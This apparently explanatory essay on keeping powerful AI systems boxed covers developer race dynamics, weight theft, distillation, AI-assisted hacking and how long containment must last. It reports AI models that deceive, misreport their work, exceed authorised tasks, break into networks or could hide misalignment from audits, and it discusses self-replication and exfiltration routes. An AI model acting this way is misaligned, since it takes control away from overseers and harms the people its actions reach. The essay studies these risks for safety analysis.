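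If both teams know both capabilities, say 0.8 and 0.5, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.3, the gap between them. The weaker team could then overtake it only with a safety level below zero, which is impossible. If the stronger team were any more careful, the weaker one could win by taking an enormous risk, and with *e* = 1 it would rather do that than lose. More generally, the leader's safety is the gap divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Two capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so with *e* = 1 the average chance of disaster is 67%.

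If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise. With two teams and *e* = 1, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so the winner's safety averages one third and the chance of disaster is again 67%.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
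|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also rises when teams learn about capabilities, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know how its capability compares with its rivals' has no special reason to take risks. Whether knowing every team's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own depends on the other parameters. Full knowledge can be safer when enmity and µ are both low.

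Making capability more important always lowers the risk. If µ rises from 1 to 3 for the two hostile teams, the three risks fall to 0%, 15% and 30%. At high µ, adding teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats four others.

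These percentages assume that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so they are not forecasts. The directions of the effects are more useful. The dispute about tools matters to the race because µ depends on how much better an agent is than an oracle. If an agent is only slightly better, a team gains little by unboxing its system, so µ is effectively high and the race is fairly safe. If Gwern is right that agents are much better, µ is low and the race is less safe.

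The model is too optimistic about boxed oracles in assuming that the danger ends once a careful team wins. A rival could still release an unboxed system a few months later. The model also assumes that each team counts a disaster as a total loss, but a company might expect other people to bear most of the damage. On the other hand, the model leaves out customers who prefer safer products and laws that punish careless ones.

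### When one misjudgement is enough

A dangerous release can happen without a race, or even a selfish developer. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take some step alone. Each member estimates the step's value with some error, so a harmful step goes ahead if just one member overestimates its value enough to take it.

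The chance that at least one developer wrongly releases its oracle grows with the number of developers, just as the chance that an oracle talks someone into something harmful grows with the number of its readers. If five developers each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a release safe, the chance of at least one bad release is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With twenty developers, it would be 88%. Developers also face the decision again with each new generation of models. If five developers faced it three times, with independent errors each time, the chance of at least one bad release would be about 79%.

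Real developers' errors are correlated because developers hire from the same universities, run similar tests and read each other's papers. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance that at least one errs would stay at 10%, so the true figure for one round is probably between 10% and 41%. Adding a developer with very different methods or a much lower estimate of the risks would raise that figure.

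Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. They could talk and pool evidence, or each could estimate the step's value assuming everyone else has decided against it, as a sensible bidder allows for the fact that the winner of an auction has usually overestimated the prize. In their example, true values and errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above 0, but each of two people should wait for an estimate of 0.54, and each of four for 1. If the five developers added a margin of 1, each one's chance of error would drop from 10% to about 1.1%, and the chance of at least one bad release would drop from 41% to about 5.5%.

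Pooling evidence could backfire in a race, because knowing that a rival is close behind makes a team less careful. Developers could partly avoid this by sharing what they learn about dangers without revealing their progress. But the strongest evidence that a system is dangerous is often a demonstration of what it can do, which also shows how far its developer has got.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticizes the principle, noting that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history doesn't clearly support it. Many good things happened because somebody went ahead without general consent. That is a serious objection to applying the principle everywhere, but it has less force when nobody can undo the step. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.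 A company likewise can't recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, though it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

### What developers did in 2026

Three events in 2026 show how developers weigh caution against competition. None involved a boxed oracle. An unreleased model is not necessarily boxed, because employees may still use it as an agent.

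In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead, where a lead is the time between one developer reaching a capability and others reaching it. This closely resembles the race model with public information, in which the leader's safety depends on the gap to the next team. The policy is reasonable for one company, since a developer that paused with close rivals would mostly lose the market to them. But if every developer adopted it and several were equally advanced, none of them would pause. The policy describes what Anthropic would do in future, and the company did later halt some of its riskier training after its models broke into outside organisations.

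OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, which calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference.

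The faults came partly from the qualities that make an agent worth buying. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the model had become less "lazy", and so less inclined to give up on hard tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. An oracle would avoid much of this conflict, because persistence does less harm in a system that can only answer questions.

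The decision shows that a leading company will sometimes give up a launch in the middle of a race. It is weaker evidence about a model that is dangerous only to outsiders. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so safety and commercial interest partly coincided. Earlier in September, when they diverged more, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had reached what the company calls the "critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown weaknesses and develop attacks on secure systems without step-by-step human help. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that OpenAI would restrict the full abilities to a small group.

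By November the argument had moved on to whether the companies should ever release their strongest models. Mills reported on 24 November, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. The sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so the report is better evidence that the dispute exists than of how many employees take each side.

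An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson questioned the idea behind the proposal: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. It also said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

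Because the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, Anthropic's point is correct, though incomplete. Keeping a model internal reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but it leaves a powerful agent working inside the company. It could also lead to Sotala's case of an adviser whose advice nobody refuses, with one company's staff relying on a system that no outsider can examine.

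Some of those involved favour a middle course in which companies keep their strongest models to themselves and sell products based on them for business, science and mathematics. NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* describes a similar proposal to limit access to a small group of business and research users. If the companies sold only checked answers, this would be close to a commercial oracle. It would earn the most in fields such as mathematics and drug design, where buyers can wait for an answer and test it, and the least where a competitor offers an agent that does the whole job. The company would also have to prevent theft of the model and stop buyers from training copies on its answers. Without an agreement to slow down, it could not be sure that its rivals would also restrict access to their models.

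## How exposed is the world to AIs outside the box?

A developer that boxes its strongest model reduces the danger from that model but not from anyone else's. Suppose, for illustration, that ten systems of similar ability each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If one developer's box eliminates the risk from its system, the chance is still about 17%. The box matters much more if the boxed system is far ahead of the others, because it may then account for most of the danger.

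### Where unboxed systems come from

Unboxed systems can come from four sources:

- Rival developers train their own models and sell them as agents. These usually run on the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts.
- Some developers release open-weight models. Nobody monitors what people do with these on their own computers, and users can retrain them to stop refusing dangerous requests.
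- Thieves could copy the weights (the trained parameters) of a model that its developer meant to keep private.
- Competitors can use distillation, which means training their own model on another model's answers so that it acquires some of the same abilities.

A careful developer has little control over what its rivals sell or release, but it can do more about theft and distillation because both start from its own model.

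Safeguards on one system can also lead people to switch to another. Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Anthropic saw malicious users switch to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. The safeguards probably still prevented some harm, since the open models may have been weaker, but less than the number of blocked requests would suggest.

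### Keeping thieves out

A model's weights are a set of files, and whoever copies them gets the model's abilities without the box. A thief could turn a stolen oracle into an agent by connecting it to a browser and a bank account. The box therefore has to stop people from copying the weights as well as contain the AI. Some barriers do only one of these jobs, since a gatekeeper who would never give in to the AI might still sell a copy of it.

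*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 should stop professionals who look for easy targets, and SL3 should stop organised cybercriminals and disloyal insiders. SL4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and SL5 should withstand those states' highest-priority operations.

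Developers don't publish the security level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights. The best recent evidence about the top level, SL5, is a plan for reaching it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which lists 43 controls and aims for protection against nation states by 2028 or 2029. The plan starts with buildings, hardware and staff because developers have to plan these years ahead. A state would make an AI worth boxing a top-priority target, and a developer that hasn't begun this work is unlikely to have SL5 protection soon.

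The events of 2026 also cast doubt on the lower levels. In July, OpenAI's own agents took full control of one of its research clusters, and in October outside reviewers were still finding new weaknesses in its internal systems. The agents started from inside the company's network, as a disloyal employee would, and SL3 is meant to deal with such insiders. But a thief would also have to get the weights out, so the incident doesn't show that a theft would have succeeded.

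An oracle's narrow connection to the outside should make it easier to protect than a commercial agent. Suppose its weights fill one terabyte. A thief could copy them in under 12 days over a line that carries a megabyte per second, but would need about 32 years over one that carries a kilobyte per second, which is still faster than anyone can read. The limit works equally well against an AI trying to send itself out, but it doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

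Thieves might not need the weights if they can steal the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal this knowledge, which is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. An employee can pass some of it on in a brief conversation. A rival with this knowledge would still need chips and time to train its own model, so a leak would shorten the developer's lead but not end it immediately.

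### Learning from an oracle's answers

Distillation needs no break-in. The copier sends the stronger model, called the teacher, a large number of questions and saves the replies. It then trains its own model, the student, to give similar replies. If *q*ᵢ is a question and *a*ᵢ the teacher's answer, the training adjusts the student to reduce

−Σ log P(*a*ᵢ | *q*ᵢ),

where P is the probability the student gives to that answer. The sum is small when the student finds the teacher's answers likely. If the answers include worked reasoning, the student learns to produce the steps as well as the conclusions, and can then apply them to questions nobody asked the teacher.

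Developers routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic points out in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that competitors can also use it to acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. Anthropic adds that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which is plausible because a copier can leave the original's refusals out of the training data.

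Even a perfectly boxed oracle can leak ability through its answers, and how much it leaks depends on who reads them and how many there are. The largest campaign that Anthropic has reported involved 151 million exchanges. An oracle that answered a thousand questions a day would need more than 400 years to give that many answers. The developer could also keep the answers secret, or release only the finished drug or the repaired program. An oracle sold to the public would have much less protection, and a competitor who wanted one narrow skill might need far fewer answers.

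Short answers help here too. A "yes" or "no" carries at most one bit of information, so 151 million of them would total about 19 megabytes. A page of reasoning carries thousands of times as much information as a single "yes", but that reasoning is what makes an oracle useful for research.

### The accusations of 2026

For much of 2026, American developers accused Chinese ones of distilling their models without permission. In February, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had done this to its models over the past year, as Liu (2026) reports in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*. Anthropic then published its own figures, which grew over the year. It made its first accusation in February and its second in a June letter to two senators, which Music Business Worldwide reported in *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying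 of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) details the rest, which came in September.

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | over 16 million | up to February |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
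| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | June and July |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. Anthropic also named Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax in September. It said Alibaba had got Claude to write out its reasoning and had trained Qwen models on the results. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. In Moonshot's case, the customers saw Claude's replies and thought they came from Moonshot's model.

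On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of running similar campaigns since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

The companies have said little. TechInformed found that none of the three accused in February had responded publicly at the time, and Moonshot declined to comment in September. Alibaba had not answered a June request for comment from the state-run *Global Times*. In the same newspaper, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it.

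China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' accusations groundless and without legal basis. It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't address Anthropic's accusation that the Chinese companies also used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

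The numbers come from a company that competes with the accused companies and was asking Congress to penalise them. Even if the numbers are accurate, they count exchanges rather than abilities gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. The copiers also needed capable models of their own to train, and chips to train them on. There is good evidence that companies will go to great lengths to obtain a strong model's answers, but it doesn't show how good a model they could have built without those answers.

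There is some evidence that defences can work. According to Infobae, Anthropic said Zhipu first targeted the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, then gave up and turned to the older Opus 4.6 because Fable's protections were harder to get past. This may have delayed Zhipu, although it still got plenty of answers from the weaker model.

### What systems in outside hands can do

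The AI Security Institute measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. One range imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the institute reported that GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8 when limited to reading and writing the same amount of text. Models completed more steps when this limit was raised. In April the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

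The range had no defenders watching for intruders, and models faced no consequences for setting off alarms. The results show that models can link many stages of an attack, but are weaker evidence about whether they could do so against a well-defended company.

Real attacks provide conditions missing from tests, but without experimental controls. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to target about 30 organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Claude also made things up, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

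Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found that this way of working had spread to every kind of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, though people still chose the targets. In one case, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. In another, a group that Anthropic linked to Russian intelligence had AI test its malware against security products and rewrite it until they couldn't detect it.

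Anthropic says it picked these cases because they were notable, so typical attacks may look different. The attackers used commercial versions of Claude, and Anthropic found no hacking with its more advanced Fable and Mythos models, so the cases show what people could already do without the strongest models available.

The evidence in biology is much weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6%).

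With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells (69% to 55%), but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have lowered the novices' chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. The trial also used mid-2025 models and tested beginners. A trained biologist with a 2026 model might gain much more, or might need less help.

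An AI that could copy itself to new computers and keep running there would be especially hard to stop. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) broke this ability into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights, installing them on new machines, and keeping them running. Given ten tries at each task, the best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in nine of 20 on the hardest versions. The models could rent servers and write self-spreading programs, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

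Success rates on the separate parts overstate the danger at first, and can later understate how fast it is growing. If an AI must complete all four parts and has an independent 50% chance at each, it completes the whole process about 6% of the time. At 90% each, it succeeds about 66% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, so its scores are best read as a lower limit on what current systems can do.

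### Does attack or defence gain more?

Better AI helps attackers find weaknesses in software and helps defenders find and repair them. Which side benefits more depends a lot on timing. Suppose an attacker needs 30 days to turn a newly announced weakness into a working attack, and a company needs 20 days to install the repair. The company is then protected ten days before the attack is ready. If AI cuts the attacker's time to three days but the company's only to 15, because its staff still have to test the repair and schedule the work, the company is exposed for 12 days, even though it installs the repair faster than before.

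Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites, tested this in autumn 2026. They could let an attacker control a web server without a password. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, had known about them since at least 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (2026). Work on a repair stalled because each option the foundation's security team considered had drawbacks, and nobody could see a practical way to attack the flaws. The foundation later called the delay "a structural failure".

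In August, researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz used AI models to find practical ways to attack a flaw in PHP. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* quotes a Wiz researcher as saying that until then no attacker could have used the flaw, "at least, not a human one". The firms kept quiet while the foundation prepared a fix. The foundation planned to release it on Thursday 22 October, but on the Tuesday Calif accidentally posted a video of an attack, so the foundation released the fix a day early, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline*.

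Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks within 45 minutes of the announcement, and millions by the next day. It had switched on protection for its customers about nine hours before the announcement. The British government took 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution.

Accounts of the damage conflict. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon's security team said attackers were exploiting the flaw widely, while the PHP Foundation said it had seen no successful attack. Some of the difference may come from counting attempts rather than break-ins. Two days after the repair, the PHP project announced a related flaw in fully updated versions. The Korea Times' *Websites down* (2026) quotes Steve Kerrison, a cybersecurity lecturer, who expected that some small site owners might not hear of the problem for weeks or months.

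Large organisations seem to have come through this well, but it helped a lot that friendly researchers found the attack first and kept it secret for about two months. If a criminal group had found it in August, nobody would have been preparing a repair. The case is therefore good evidence that AI can make an old, neglected flaw dangerous, and some evidence that defenders can cope when they hear about it first.

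In the longer term, defenders have reason for hope, because a program has a limited number of flaws and each repair removes one for good. The security specialist Jake Williams expects AI to uncover more old flaws like those in PHP, but says "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". The argument works best for software that people maintain and rarely change, because new code brings new flaws and many devices never receive updates.

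OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is less hopeful. He said after the PHP episode that models can find flaws even in hardware, and that he no longer thinks people can "just patch all the bugs". According to The News International's *Sam Altman says AI is finding ‘Insane’ hardware-level bugs we never expected*, he wants to rebuild internet security around AI defences and considers open models that people run on their own machines a risk. Critics reply that calling AI too powerful to contain helps OpenAI avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. OpenAI would also profit from selling such defences, but that doesn't make Altman wrong about hardware, which often can't be repaired remotely.

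Protecting people from a new disease takes much longer than patching a web server. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best, so defenders are far behind even if they learn of the disease on the day it appears. We can therefore infer little about biology from evidence that defences are working in computing.

### Could a swarm of agents take over the internet?

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much more alarming forecast. Writing about the attack on Hugging Face, which did little damage, he argued that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could have been catastrophic. He worried that in 6–12 months (March to September 2027), such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Tom's Guide's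 *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes the passage at length.

Many security specialists thought an AI takeover of the internet unlikely. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University says the internet consists of many separate networks, with millions of routers that come from different manufacturers and run different systems, so an attack that works on one may fail on another. Greg Notch, a security executive whom Sabin interviewed, called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent endless disasters if they don't have to explain the steps. Amodei gave few specifics, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had reduced safeguards.

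The PHP flaws weaken the argument from diversity because most websites depend on PHP, even though routers may differ. A handful of companies also supply much of the software that businesses use. Rahul Madduluri, a security company founder, told Sabin that agents could have a global effect by compromising only a few widely used suppliers. That would fall well short of controlling the entire internet, but Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that a disaster wouldn't have to involve the whole internet.

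The sceptics' better argument is that a swarm of AI agents needs more computing power than an ordinary botnet. A botnet costs its owner almost nothing, because the malicious program is small and runs on the victims' machines. The agents need a large model, which runs on scarce, expensive chips that a hijacked web server or home router doesn't have. The company that runs a commercial model can cut the agents off, and somebody has to pay for the computers to run an open-weight one. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

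The need for computing power limits attackers, but not always tightly. In one case Anthropic describes, criminals stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, with somebody else paying for the computing power. Millions of agents would be much harder to hide than one stolen key. But the limit would be much weaker if attackers could run a capable enough model on the ordinary computers they hijack, which depends on how soon today's strongest abilities reach small models that anyone can download.

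## How long would the box have to hold?

The computing power that AI agents need slows attackers down today, but it won't do so for long. In August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, models that fit on consumer graphics chips were matching the best models within a year. A box is temporary protection too. Even if it never fails, other developers will eventually build systems as capable as the one inside. How long it has to hold depends on what its owner is waiting for, and there are four possibilities:

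- Researchers establish that the boxed system is aligned.
- Defences outside improve until releasing the system would do only tolerable harm.
- Every other developer accepts limits that somebody can check, so the owner can switch its own system off without handing the lead to a rival.
- None of these happens, and the box has to hold for as long as the system exists.

An older forum post, *How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely*, treats containment as a temporary measure for a dangerous period of several years, during which researchers experiment on boxed systems to learn how to make later ones safe. The discussion under the post adds that even if people never prove a self-improving AI safe, the period could also end if they make runaway self-improvement impossible, which would restrain all developers.

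### How would anyone know that the wait was over?

Alignment is the hardest of these to confirm. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, warns that a capable system aware of its situation might realise it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer had to. Researchers would then see nothing wrong until it was too late to fix the problem.

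Testing is slow even when a system hides nothing. To be 95% confident that it gives a seriously harmful answer less than once in a million, testers would need about three million answers in a row without one. A system that could tell a test from real use might give only safe answers during testing and still give harmful ones in real use.

A mathematical proof would avoid this problem, but a commenter under the forum post observes that "provably safe" designs for new technologies typically aren't safe, because the theory leaves out some feature of the physical system. BoMAI's safety theorem, for example, assumes that the computer hasn't been tampered with.

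Developers would probably settle for less than proof. In a plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers audit a model during training with many methods at once, including studying its internal workings. If they see warning signs, they rewind part of the training and try again, until the model appears well aligned "as best we can tell". If they keep failing in the same ways, they change plans and try to explain why the problem looks too hard.

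How much to trust a model that passes its audits depends on how often training produces misaligned models. Suppose the audits catch nine misaligned models in ten and never reject an aligned one. If half of all candidates are misaligned, about 9% of those that pass are still misaligned. If nine candidates in ten are misaligned, about 47% of those that pass are. Passing the audits would therefore justify opening the box in the first case but not in the second, and nobody knows which case is closer to reality.

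Defences are easier to measure. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability that has spread to a given extent. It recommends adaptation partly because controlling which systems exist, and who has them, gets harder as the number of developers grows. A developer could test defences by letting its boxed system attack copies of them in a simulation, or by checking whether people install fixes before attackers can exploit the flaws.

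The second check recently failed for Firefox, a widely used browser. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders were not ready for a model that anyone could already download, and they would be even less ready for a stronger one in a box.

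Tests like these only cover attacks that somebody has thought of, which is a serious limit if the system is far more capable than its testers. Testers also have to repeat them for each new model, because defences that work on one model may fail on the next.

Restraint on other developers would remove the main reason for keeping the boxed system running, though it would not make that system any safer. Inspectors could confirm the restraint only by accounting for everyone able to build a comparable system, and it would also have to last. Kokotajlo warns that if an agreement collapsed after some years, developers would resume with perhaps 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before, so the race would go faster than if they had never paused.

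If none of the three conditions is met, the box would have to hold indefinitely. The AI Futures Project's plan lets a pause continue indefinitely while alignment remains unsolved. But a box with a constant 1% chance of failing each year has an even chance of failing within 69 years. The owner could delete the system at any time and no longer need the box, but it would give up the system's answers, and the deletion would do nothing about anyone else's AI.

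A developer's plan can also end while the danger remains. Redwood Research published a plan for an imaginary developer, Magma, that ends when AIs can replace Magma's human researchers, when the leading developers pause together for more than about four months, or when Magma willingly lets others overtake it. Replacing the researchers would be safe only if those AIs were aligned. A pause of a few months would give people more time but wouldn't end the danger. If Magma fell behind, another developer would have the most dangerous system.

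### How much time does a lead give?

The best-measured lead is that of closed models, which run only on their developers' servers, over open-weight models. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

In the same comparison, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out more than eight months apart, so the lag may be longer than four months by some measures. Models may also do better on public tests than on tasks their developers have never seen.

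Hacking ability is worth measuring separately because it directly affects how much harm an unboxed system could do. In July, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and also tested them on simulated networks. On the short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On the 32-step company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released in most of 2025.

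AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulations. It also warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Later evidence suggests open models may take longer to do so. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that CAISI and AISI then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models.

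| Source | Ability measured | Lag of open models | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | about 3 months | October 2025 |
| Epoch AI | General | 4 months | May 2026 |
| AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months | July 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months | October 2026 |

The October figure for hacking is at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the lag has grown. All these figures measure the lag from the release of a closed model. A developer that keeps its best system in a box has a longer lead over open models than the lag in the table, because the system exists for some time before outsiders can compare it with other models.

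The leading companies are often nearly tied. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which score 155.3 and 155.9 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 two weeks later, and Meta's Muse Spark reached 155.1 on 8 April. Each score has an uncertainty range about ten points wide, so it is unclear which company was ahead. A careful developer in this group would have had between zero and about two months before a rival's system matched its own.

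### How much time would people need?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time defenders have to prepare for a dangerous AI ability. The buffer begins when people can clearly forecast that AI will soon have the ability, and it ends when the ability is widely available.

Toner prefers this approach to trying to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands permanently. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but reproducing any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today often runs on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later, so a permanent ban would require monitoring more and more people, with less and less success. AISI's prices are consistent with this. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12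 per task, compared with $15.17 for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

There are two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay the release of open models, so that it ends later, or researchers can forecast abilities sooner, so that it starts earlier. If tests gave six months' warning of a new hacking ability, and open models then took another six months to catch up, defenders would have a year. A boxed oracle could help with forecasting, because its developer can study a dangerous ability before anyone else has it.

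Toner's examples show how much there is to do in that time. Governments could help power grid operators and hospitals rework their security. Software companies could build the best models into defensive products before attackers get similar ones. Governments could also prepare for disease outbreaks by stockpiling protective equipment, expanding monitoring, and developing drugs that work on many viruses at once. Toner describes these as sketches rather than expert recommendations.

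Only some of this can be done in six months. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Defenders also gain something when open models catch up. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack. But an organisation that replaces its equipment every ten years won't be ready in time, however good the advice it gets.

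Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short, particularly if several new threats arrive together. A buffer can also end without warning if somebody finds a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She limits her argument to people misusing AI, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that take power for themselves, because people have no experience of that problem.

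Solving alignment would probably take longer than repairing software. Kokotajlo thinks three months is nowhere near enough and that it will probably take more than a year. He doubts that even a decade would be enough if only humans did the research. He expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and perhaps repeat long training runs with a different design. Safety measures may also slow the training.

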